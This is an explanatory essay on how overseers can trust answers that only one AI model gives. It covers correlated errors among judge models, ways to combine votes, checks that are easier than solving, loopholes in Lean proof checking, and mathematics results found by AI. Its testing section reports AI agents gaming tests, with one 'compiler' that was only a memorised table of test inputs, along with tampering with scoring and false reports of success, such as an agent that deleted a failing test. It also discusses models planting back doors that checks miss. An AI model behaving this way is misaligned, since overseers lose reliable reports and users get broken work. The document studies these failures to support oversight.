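With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this formula gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. If the eight models that oppose Model A had errors as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, they would carry about 2.1 effective votes. In the earlier calculations, a 95% model could overrule three independent 70% models but not four, so as a rough guide, A would outweigh all eight.

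All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges with the same error rates would be right on 99.99% of their unanimous labels. Part of this gap may come from the human labels, since people also disagree about some of these sentences, and a model that disagrees with most of the 100 readers is not always wrong. Unanimity is also more informative in some subjects than in others, as Liu's results for mathematics and science showed.

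Better ways of combining the judges' votes recover little of what a panel loses when its judges share mistakes. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy, and also tried a statistical method that estimates each judge's typical errors. Even when given the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges make mistakes independently.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three benchmarks. In every trio, the strongest member missed at least one question that another member answered correctly. Yet majority voting beat the strongest member in only 9.95% of trios on the first benchmark, 4.68% on the second and 0.61% on the third. On average, voting scored between 2.7 and 7.1 points below the strongest member, so an operator who knew which model was best would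 usually have got more accurate answers by using it alone.

### Recovering minority answers without an outside check

Several methods try to find correct minority answers using only what the models produce. The obvious one is to ask another model to choose. He et al. had GPT-4o read the debates that ended in a two-to-one split and decide whether to overturn the majority. It made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. GPT-4o had some ability to identify correct lone answers, since the ones it chose were right 43% of the time, compared with 25.5% for all lone answers. But when a wrong reversal lowers accuracy as much as a correct one raises it, a method has to be right more than half the time to help.

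A conventional statistical classifier trained on 22 features of each debate did better. The features include whether the lone model kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often the others endorsed its reasoning. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features, such as a score for the quality of each side's argument. The classifier overturned the majority only when it was fairly confident, and it was right 39 times and wrong 9 times. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 10.

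The classifier's success depended on the subject. On school mathematics, it recovered 11 of the 16 correct lone answers with no wrong reversals, because a model that has found a specific arithmetic error behaves quite differently from a model that has made one. On commonsense questions, it recovered only 3 of 54. Most of the wrong reversals came from exam questions in science and technology, where the mistaken lone model defended its answer much as a correct one would.

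He and colleagues also set a separate confidence threshold for each benchmark using its known answers, which probably inflates the result. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain fell to 1.1 points. Even without correcting for this, 39 of 48 reversals were correct (81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 90%). In the earlier example, where a bad answer does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, releasing an answer unchecked is worthwhile only if it has at least a 91% chance of being good.

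Another approach is to examine the reasoning where the answers diverge instead of the whole debate. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) does this so that an answer gets no automatic advantage from having many supporters. The method is meant for cases where several models reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. Its weakness is that the auditing model may find that reasoning convincing for the same reasons the others did.

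#### Training a model to combine solutions

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model specifically to combine other models' solutions. Their aggregator, AggLM, reads a mathematics problem with eight attempted solutions and writes a final one. It can adopt one of the eight, correct it, or join parts of several. They trained it by reinforcement learning as follows:

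1. Take about 40,000 problems with known answers, and sample 128 solutions to each from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.
2. Divide these solutions into sets of eight. Call a set hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise.
3. Keep all the hard sets, and add half as many easy ones.
4. Have the aggregator write a final solution for each set, and reward it only if the answer is correct.

AggLM scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, when trained on the mixture from the third step, compared with 46.1% when trained only on hard sets and 46.7% when trained on every available set. Training on mostly easy sets gives an aggregator little practice at overruling a majority, while training only on hard sets gives it few rewards to learn from and no examples in which the majority is right.

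The results on four contests, each with 30 problems, were as follows:

| Contest | Majority vote | Same model without this training | AggLM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

AggLM closed between 27% and 57% of the oracle gap, though some of its correct answers may not have been among the original eight. It also helped with solutions from Qwen3-8B, a larger model, raising the score from 44.6% to 53.0% on HMMT 2024, a university-run contest, but only from 78.7% to 79.7% on AIME 2025. When the solutions came from Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that picked the solution it rated highest usually did worse than a simple vote.

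AggLM helped most when the most common answer had few of the eight votes. When one answer dominated, AggLM did about as well as voting, so it would probably not pick out many correct answers when the other seven solutions agree on a wrong one. All eight solutions also came from the same model, so whether a correct answer was in the minority depended partly on luck in sampling. A panel with one much stronger member would be harder to judge, because the aggregator may have to follow a proof unlike anything in its training. Training the aggregator also requires problems with known answers, which operators won't have for the questions where a stronger model is most useful.

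#### Breaking up shared mistakes

A correct answer can also win a vote if the wrong answers differ from each other. Li and Li give an example in which each sample is correct with probability 0.3, wrong with probability 0.6, and otherwise gives no answer. If all the wrong samples give the same answer, the correct answer wins a vote of 16 samples only 7.4% of the time. If the wrong samples are spread evenly over 32 answers, the correct answer wins 88.7% of the time, even though each sample is no more accurate.

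In a word-sorting task, shuffling the input words before each sample caused mistakes that depended on word order to produce a different wrong answer each time. The most common answer was then correct 21.1 percentage points more often, while the accuracy of individual samples hardly changed.

This works when the correct answer is fairly common but a mistake is even more common. It would do little for the counting problem if B and C overlooked the special case under every wording of the question and only A ever answered 84. The operator also needs to vary the question in a way that changes the mistakes but not the correct answer, which is easier for sorting words than for reviewing a contract.

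#### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy devised a rule for finding the right answer when only a minority of a crowd knows it. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicted, and the rule selects it even though it is the minority answer.

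In the counting problem, suppose A predicts that only 30% of the panel will answer 84, because the special case is easy to miss. B and C missed it and each predict 5%. The average prediction is 13%, but one model in three, or 33%, actually gives that answer, so 84 is surprisingly popular and wins. If A had instead reached 84 through a careless mistake and treated it as obvious, it might have predicted 95%. The average would then be 35%, slightly more than the actual share, and the rule would correctly choose 72.

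With only three models, the result depends heavily on A's prediction. If A makes the careless mistake but predicts 85% instead of 95%, the average falls to 32% and the wrong answer wins. The argument for the rule applies to large crowds whose members share background information and draw sensible conclusions from it, so that individual errors like this average out. Language models also have to be able to predict each other's answers, a different skill from answering the question.

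*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related rule for language models, Inverse Surprising Popularity, and a method for weighting votes. Both use the models' answers and information about how those answers relate to each other, which could help a panel discount agreement between models that usually agree.

The original rule gives little protection against a malicious model. It favours an answer whose author correctly predicts that few others will give it, and a model that plants a back door can predict this as well as an expert can. If A wrote a program with a hidden flaw and truthfully predicted that no other model would write the same program, its program would be as surprisingly popular as a correct proof that only A could find.

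## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Solving a hard Sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes about a minute. The checker confirms that the grid keeps the printed digits and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. The checker doesn't need to be able to solve the puzzle, and it doesn't matter how many other solvers filled in a different grid. When checking is this much easier than solving, an overseer can check an answer that only one model gave and ignore the vote among models.

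Most answers are harder to check than a Sudoku grid, and the check often covers less of what the overseer wants to know:

| Lone answer | What the checker needs | What the check costs | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solution | The printed puzzle and the rules | About a minute | Whether the puzzle has other solutions |
| Factors of a large number | The number and a way to multiply | Well under a second | Whether the factors split further |
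| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement and a proof checker | Computing time, plus an expert's time to read the statement | Whether the formal statement says what the question meant |
| Program with tests | Test cases and a safe place to run them | Minutes, once someone has written the tests | Every input and condition the tests omit |
| Drug candidate | Laboratory work, then trials in patients | Years | Rare or slow side effects |
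| Forecast | The outcome, and many other forecasts from the same source | Waiting for the date | Whether one success was skill or luck |
| Strategic plan | Someone to carry it out | The full cost of the plan, including any harm | What a different plan would have achieved |

Someone who factors 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn finds the first factor, 83, on the 23rd try. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and the difference in effort grows enormously for numbers with hundreds of digits.

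Checking drugs, forecasts and plans requires waiting for events in the world, and even then the results can be inconclusive. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in 1,000. If a forecaster gives 100 events a 70% chance each, anywhere from 61 to 79 of them could easily happen even if every probability was correct, so a single outcome is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill.

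### What makes an answer easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes asymmetry of verification as the idea that "some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve". He also gives examples of tasks that are no easier to verify than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

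Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It lists five conditions for easy verification:

- everyone agrees which solutions are good;
- a check takes only seconds;
- a checker can handle many solutions at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

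These conditions suit training, in which a model makes a huge number of attempts. An overseer with a single answer can often wait a day for the result and may need only a pass or a fail. An agreed standard and an accurate result matter much more, because wrongly accepting one answer could release something harmful. Factoring has about as good a check as an overseer could get, even though it doesn't meet the last condition, since a wrong factor gives no hint of how close it was.

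People can also make answers easier to check by preparing materials such as an answer key or test cases in advance. This is well worth the effort when thousands of answers go through the same check. It is harder to justify for a lone answer to a new question, because the check may never be used again.

Verifier's law creates a problem for oversight because if developers train models against every check they have, the models get a lot of practice at passing those checks, including in ways nobody intended.

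### When an adversary chooses what to check

The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the usual examples are a biased sample, because people who study algorithms tend to think of NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check by definition. As a counterexample, the post points out that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

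One commenter compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that checking it would take special instruments, the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, an overseer that can't tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. The overseer then only needs to be able to check the kind of answer it is willing to accept.

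The post's author replies that checking gets hard mainly when there is an adversary, because the checker must then handle any input the adversary might pick. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every flaw. Sending answers back also helps less against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems obviously safe but isn't.

The commenter answers that defenders can use the asymmetry too. Finding a vulnerability in a large program is hard, but confirming a reported one is usually easy, for instance by attacking the program. A second model could search for flaws while the overseer checks its reports. Another participant objects that confirming the reported flaws doesn't show that none remain, since that would require ruling out every possible attack.

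When only one model can produce an answer, the right check therefore depends on why the answer might be bad. The check in the earlier example caught 99% of honest mistakes but only half of planted back doors.

Another commenter points out that engineers often avoid the problem by restricting what people may submit. Many websites accept a few simple formatting marks instead of HTML, because it is easy to write harmless HTML but hard to verify that it is harmless. An overseer can likewise accept answers only in a form designed for checking.

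### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that accepts only proofs in a formal language with fixed rules of inference. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, the process goes like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement. It uses exact definitions, many of them from a shared library called Mathlib.
2. A person or a model writes the proof, usually as a series of high-level instructions such as "use induction".
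3. Lean expands these instructions into a proof term, which is a complete record of every inference.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the proof term. It confirms that each inference obeys the rules and that together they prove exactly the statement from step 1.

Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof or the software that expanded it, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof term they produce. Suppose the formal statement in the counting problem is that the count is 84, and the kernel accepts Model A's proof. Then 72 is wrong, however many models gave that answer.

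The overseer doesn't have to read the proof either. Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, but the theorem fits on one line.

Proof checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a very short, bogus proof of that theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Running a proof through a second, independently written kernel gives some protection against errors in the first.

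A second kernel can't catch everything. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, presents six small Lean files that each contain a trick. Most appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and all six compiled. Two relied on an unproved assumption or a placeholder, and a command that lists a proof's assumptions exposed them. One bypassed the kernel, and replaying the proof caught it. The other three tampered with definitions or types, and both kernels accepted them. For example, if a file redefines "5" to mean 4, then 2 + 2 = 5 does follow. Only a person who read the statement and its definitions would notice such changes.

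### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Honest translation errors can have the same effect as these tricks. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. A faithful formal version says that if the set isn't empty, it contains a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. The paper describes two plausible mistakes:

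- The translator forgets to require that the set isn't empty. The statement is then false, so nobody can prove it, and the failure may reveal the mistake.
- The translator swaps the order, so that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. The kernel accepts a proof of it, and nothing looks wrong.

*FaithformBench* (2026) names such errors. In "error induction", a true claim becomes a false formal statement. In "silent correction", a false claim becomes a true formal statement. "Semantic drift" covers other changes of meaning. A working kernel protects against error induction because it rejects any attempted proof of a false statement. Silent correction is more dangerous for an overseer. If Model A's answer is wrong and its formal version fixes the mistake, a valid proof will seem to support the wrong answer.

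*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 198. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these, or 27%, differed in meaning from the textbook statements. Some errors were subtle, as with the statement that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation looked right, but Lean's Mathlib library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

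Feedback from Lean helped GPT-5.2 produce more valid translations, but a larger share of them had the wrong meaning. When the model could see Lean's error messages, its valid translations rose from 54 to 203, and those that failed the researchers' test of meaning rose from 9 (17% of the valid translations) to 76 (37%). The model kept repairing its statements until they compiled, and some repairs changed the statements' meaning.

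Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 valid translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only four. The true number could be higher, since Opus 5.5 took part in the review and nobody reviewed the translations the judge had accepted.

As models improve, a fallible judge's rejections are more often wrong. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% of its rejections are correct, and an overseer who always followed this judge would discard mostly faithful translations.

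Overseers also have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the answer depends on. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never said it did.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that a checked formal proof may offer no support for the written argument it came from. The paper found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to OpenAI's written proof. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops. The mismatch matters to readers who want to use or extend the written argument, but an overseer who needs only the result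 can accept any valid proof of the right statement.

Some critics object to relying on proof checkers at all. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes credible when people read, criticise and absorb it, and that large numbers of unread proofs waste their limited attention. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) calls believing a claim because Lean has verified it "basically an appeal to authority". These are good reasons for mathematicians to keep studying proofs, but an overseer can release the count of 84 before anyone understands why it is 84, provided that someone understands the question well enough to confirm that the formal statement matches it.

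It is safest if someone other than Model A writes that statement before A answers. In the counting problem, the statement would define the objects to be counted and leave a blank for the number. A could then fill in the blank and supply a proof, but couldn't change the question.

### Software tests and how models game them

Testing a program follows a similar sequence. Someone turns the requirements into test cases, each with an input and an expected result. A test system then runs the program on each input and compares the output with the expected result. A pass shows that the program gave the expected results on those inputs, but it is only indirect evidence about all other inputs. If a program fails only on one particular 64-bit number, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of including it.

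A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the property it states. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a data compression library that an AI converted to Lean and proved correct. The theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data under about a gigabyte returns the original. It doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller, so a program that left its input unchanged could satisfy it too.

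Tests are the only check on most programs, and AI agents can pass them without building what the user asked for. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features as a real user would. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gap for programs under 10,000 lines was 21 points, but some programs over 25,000 lines had a gap of 100 points. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

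The researchers call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent optimised its test score at the expense of the real task. Some of the gap may instead be an ordinary failure to make separate features work together. Either way, the software worked much less well than its scores on the visible tests suggested.

More recent tests show that some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring system. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

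Even a cheating rate of 0.8% can be a serious problem for lone answers. Suppose a model cheats its way past the tests in 0.8% of its attempts at any task. If it honestly solves a task in 80% of attempts, only about 1% of its passing programs are cheats. If it honestly solves a very hard task in 1% of attempts, 44% are cheats. The hardest tasks are also the ones that only one model is likely to pass.

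Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

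Programs that pass their tests without cheating can still be unsuitable for use. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review code changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

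Overseers can make tests harder to game by keeping some of them secret and running them where the program can't read or alter them. But the secret tests lose their value if developers keep choosing whichever program scores best on them.

### Answers that come with a certificate

A stronger model can supply a certificate with its answer, meaning extra information that makes the answer easy to check. The forum discussion includes the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. Making one is easy, but recognising one can require factoring it. If whoever made the number also supplies the two primes as a certificate, the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that both are prime, which is quick. Model A's proof is likewise a certificate for 84. An overseer can reject any answer that comes without a usable certificate.

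Sometimes the checker has to ask questions instead. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two socks that a friend says are different colours. The colour-blind person puts the socks behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the socks were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

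This is a simple interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited ability questions a much more powerful prover. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the two properties that it must have:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a tiny probability.

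Soundness has to hold against every strategy the prover could use, so it doesn't matter whether the prover is malicious. Where such a proof exists, it resolves the concern about adversaries raised in the forum post.

Researchers have trained "self-proving models" to convince a fixed, handwritten verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that soundness holds against every prover, and that training affects only how often the model convinces the verifier. A badly trained model would therefore cause the overseer to lose good answers, but not to accept bad ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) instead uses trained verifiers, which could cover tasks that nobody can specify exactly but can also make mistakes. According to *Trust but Verify*, a language model acting as verifier may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones when it is near the limit of its ability.

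Interactive proofs are harder to use when correctness depends on human judgement, as with a long legal contract. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a proof that no method with a single prover works efficiently for every task of this kind. If one wrong judgement can change the result, the verifier has to check every judgement. The paper also shows that efficient checking is possible when a small share of wrong judgements would not change the result. In one version, the prover first sends checksums that commit it to its answers, and the verifier then spot-checks a few of the underlying judgements.

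Spot checks are much better at catching errors that affect many passages than errors that affect few. If 50 of a contract's 1,000 passages are wrong, a person who reads 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one passage is wrong, the chance is about 6%. Spot checks can therefore show that a contract is mostly sound, but they are poor protection against a single planted clause.

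#### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to explain its answers in a way that a weaker model can check. When Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school mathematics in 2024, the model trained this way got 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. They called the loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid it by separating the two jobs:

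1. Train a solver to get as many answers right as possible.
2. Train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them, without changing the final answers.
3. Train the translator in a second, "sneaky" role, in which it writes convincing solutions with wrong answers.
4. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including the sneaky ones, and repeat the process.

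The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of its translated solutions were right. A model trained with a version of the older method scored 22.3%. The sneaky translator also took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee prove that at a perfect equilibrium the verifier would accept every correct translated solution and no incorrect solution of any kind, but real training only approximates this. Their experiments used small models and school mathematics, and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

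### Lone answers that a check alone can release

A check can settle a lone answer without support from other models if it would reject every wrong answer, however cleverly constructed, and if the overseer only needs the answer to pass. Sudoku grids and factorisations can be settled this way. So can the answer 84, if someone other than Model A has confirmed the formal statement, the proof uses no unapproved assumptions, and a second kernel accepts it. A report of a security flaw can also be settled this way if it includes a working demonstration.

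With such a check, the share of lone answers that are right matters much less. In the earlier example, releasing a good answer was worth 100, and a check cost 5 and passed 90% of good answers. If the check never passes a bad answer, it is worth running whenever more than about 6% of lone answers are good, however harmful the bad ones might be.

Passing tests isn't generally enough for a program to qualify. It may be enough when a failure would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as with a script that renames photographs on a computer with a full backup. A program that controls a payment system needs more, such as a proof of its most important properties and a review of whatever the proof leaves out.

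No quick check can justify giving a new drug to patients, acting on a forecast or adopting a strategic plan. An overseer can still approve a smaller step, such as testing the drug in a laboratory, and check parts of a plan, such as the arithmetic in its budget.

Even when a check is conclusive, the overseer can release only part of what the model wrote, such as a checked count of 84 without its proof. The count is a single number, but the model could write the proof in many ways, which leaves more room for hidden content.

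## Scientific results that one AI system found first

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with known answers. In the second half of 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic answered open research questions, some of them decades old. When each answer first appeared, usually no other system had given the same one.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can split a large matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to them, and repeat the process within each block. This takes about n^2.81 operations, because 2^2.81 is about 7. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, since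 the product has n² entries. By 2024 researchers had lowered the upper limit on ω to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

An unreleased OpenAI model proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. OpenAI released the proof that ω is at most 9/4 on 2 October 2026, and a 111-page proof that no method can do better on 24 November. Even without counting additions, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is about 2.8 million for n = 1,000.

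The second proof works by contradiction. The model showed that any method that beat 9/4 by a fixed margin could be used to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the entries in a list are different. It also proved a minimum size for these networks. Repeated shrinking would eventually take a network below that minimum, so the faster method can't exist.

OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in the proof checker Lean. The formal statement covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the written theorem also allows division. Maier notes that this makes little difference, because Strassen showed in 1973 that programs can generally do without division without affecting the exponent. The Lean proof does not cover the exact minimum of n^(9/4)/2. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported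 an outside rebuild of the proof from 592 files. Two separately written kernels accepted the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms.

#### What outsiders added by proving it again

The proof of the upper limit is 13 pages long and shows that a fast method must exist without constructing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which the method would beat earlier ones. Within four weeks, Shpilka (2026) supplied an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three days later, Pass (2026) published another in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

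Pass's construction multiplies one polynomial, A, by many other polynomials, P₁, P₂ and so on, in the variable z, with less computation than doing each multiplication separately.

1. Form c differences between neighbours: P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, and so on.
2. Multiply each difference by A.
3. Multiply the results by 1, z, z² and so on, and add them up. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves A × P₁ and, much further along, a shifted copy of A × P with the last number, c + 1.
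4. Read off A × P₁, then use the differences to recover the other products one by one.

So c multiplications give c + 1 products. The cancellation also leaves a run of empty positions between the two surviving products, and Pass uses the gap to carry part of one more. Repeating this in many variables and converting the result into a rule for multiplying matrices gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

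At c = 10 this is 2.367, slightly better than the old record. At c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

OpenAI proved the upper limit for complex numbers. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, then gave a simpler proof that works over every field, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) explains how to extend it to integers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) shows that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4.

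These researchers had all read OpenAI's proof, so they did not reach the result independently. Their work is still stronger evidence than a reviewer's approval. Pass replaced the most abstract part of the argument with an explicit calculation, so a mistake in that part would not carry over to the new proof. The new proofs cover only the upper limit, and the Lean proof is the main check on the lower limit.

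None of this speeds up real programs. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are so large that it would be slower than ordinary methods on any matrix a computer could store.

### A result that OpenAI did not announce

Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University read the 111-page paper after its release and found a second major result in it. The minimum size for networks that test whether a list has repeated entries also implies a minimum size for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine two bits. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a New Scientist report of 4 December, researchers had previously proved only that circuits for such problems need a number of gates proportional to the length of the input. The new minimum grows faster than the input length. Such minimums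 bear on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Better evidence than the news reports comes from Lean. OpenAI had formalised the limit for its own kind of network but not for circuits, and Go Check Yourself supplied the missing step. It translates any circuit with n inputs and s gates into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes, so a very small circuit would give an impossibly small network. For a list of 2^w numbers with 2w bits each, and n bits in all, a circuit needs more than

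(n × w^η − 3n) / 4

gates once w is large enough. The number η is greater than 0, but the proof doesn't give its value. If η were 0.01, the formula would be negative until w passed 3^100. A lower limit would also be trivially true if no circuit could do the job at all, so Go Check Yourself constructed one that works for every list size.

Faisal writes that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the result. OpenAI did not answer New Scientist's questions, so this claim is based on the company's silence. The paper contains a prose passage that connects its networks to circuits, so the model had done most of the reasoning, but neither the paper nor OpenAI presented the result as progress on a problem open since the 1970s. The result was probably also harder to notice because the paper was, in Zamir's words, "poorly written, long and obfuscated".

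An overseer worried about hidden content might have released only the checked number 9/4 and withheld the proof. That would have answered the question about matrices, but the circuit result would have stayed in the withheld pages. Letting trusted specialists read such pages would preserve some of their value.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Textbook algorithms take about n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ steps for a network of n points. Despite decades of effort, nobody had lowered either exponent, and researchers came to assume that nobody could. They used these two assumptions, called the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, to argue that many other problems are hard too.

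Both hypotheses are false. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) give algorithms that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save less than 2% of the work, even if each step took no longer than before. The result's importance is theoretical, because a great many arguments relied on the exponents being exactly 2 and 3.

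An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Anthropic model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. The model instead found the algorithm, which solves that problem faster. The session produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input.

The algorithm relies on existing conversions that turn both problems into the task of calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. An algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 calculates every entry of such a product. The new algorithm follows one of Coppersmith's methods but skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Researchers had designed the conversions to show that problems were hard, but the same conversions also make it possible to solve all of those problems faster by using the new algorithm.

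Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified it, replaced one of the model's conversions with published ones, and added a version that answers queries about entries not chosen in advance. They took full responsibility for the paper, which appeared on 5 October. An Anthropic model then certified the main results in Lean. The two researchers had already judged whether these were the theorems the field cared about, which Lean can't check.

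The new exponents are not the best possible, and the paper mentions improvements it does not pursue. No known algorithm yet takes fewer than about n² steps to decide whether three of n points lie on a line. Researchers had shown only that this problem is at least as hard as 3SUM, so a faster algorithm for 3SUM doesn't help with it.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

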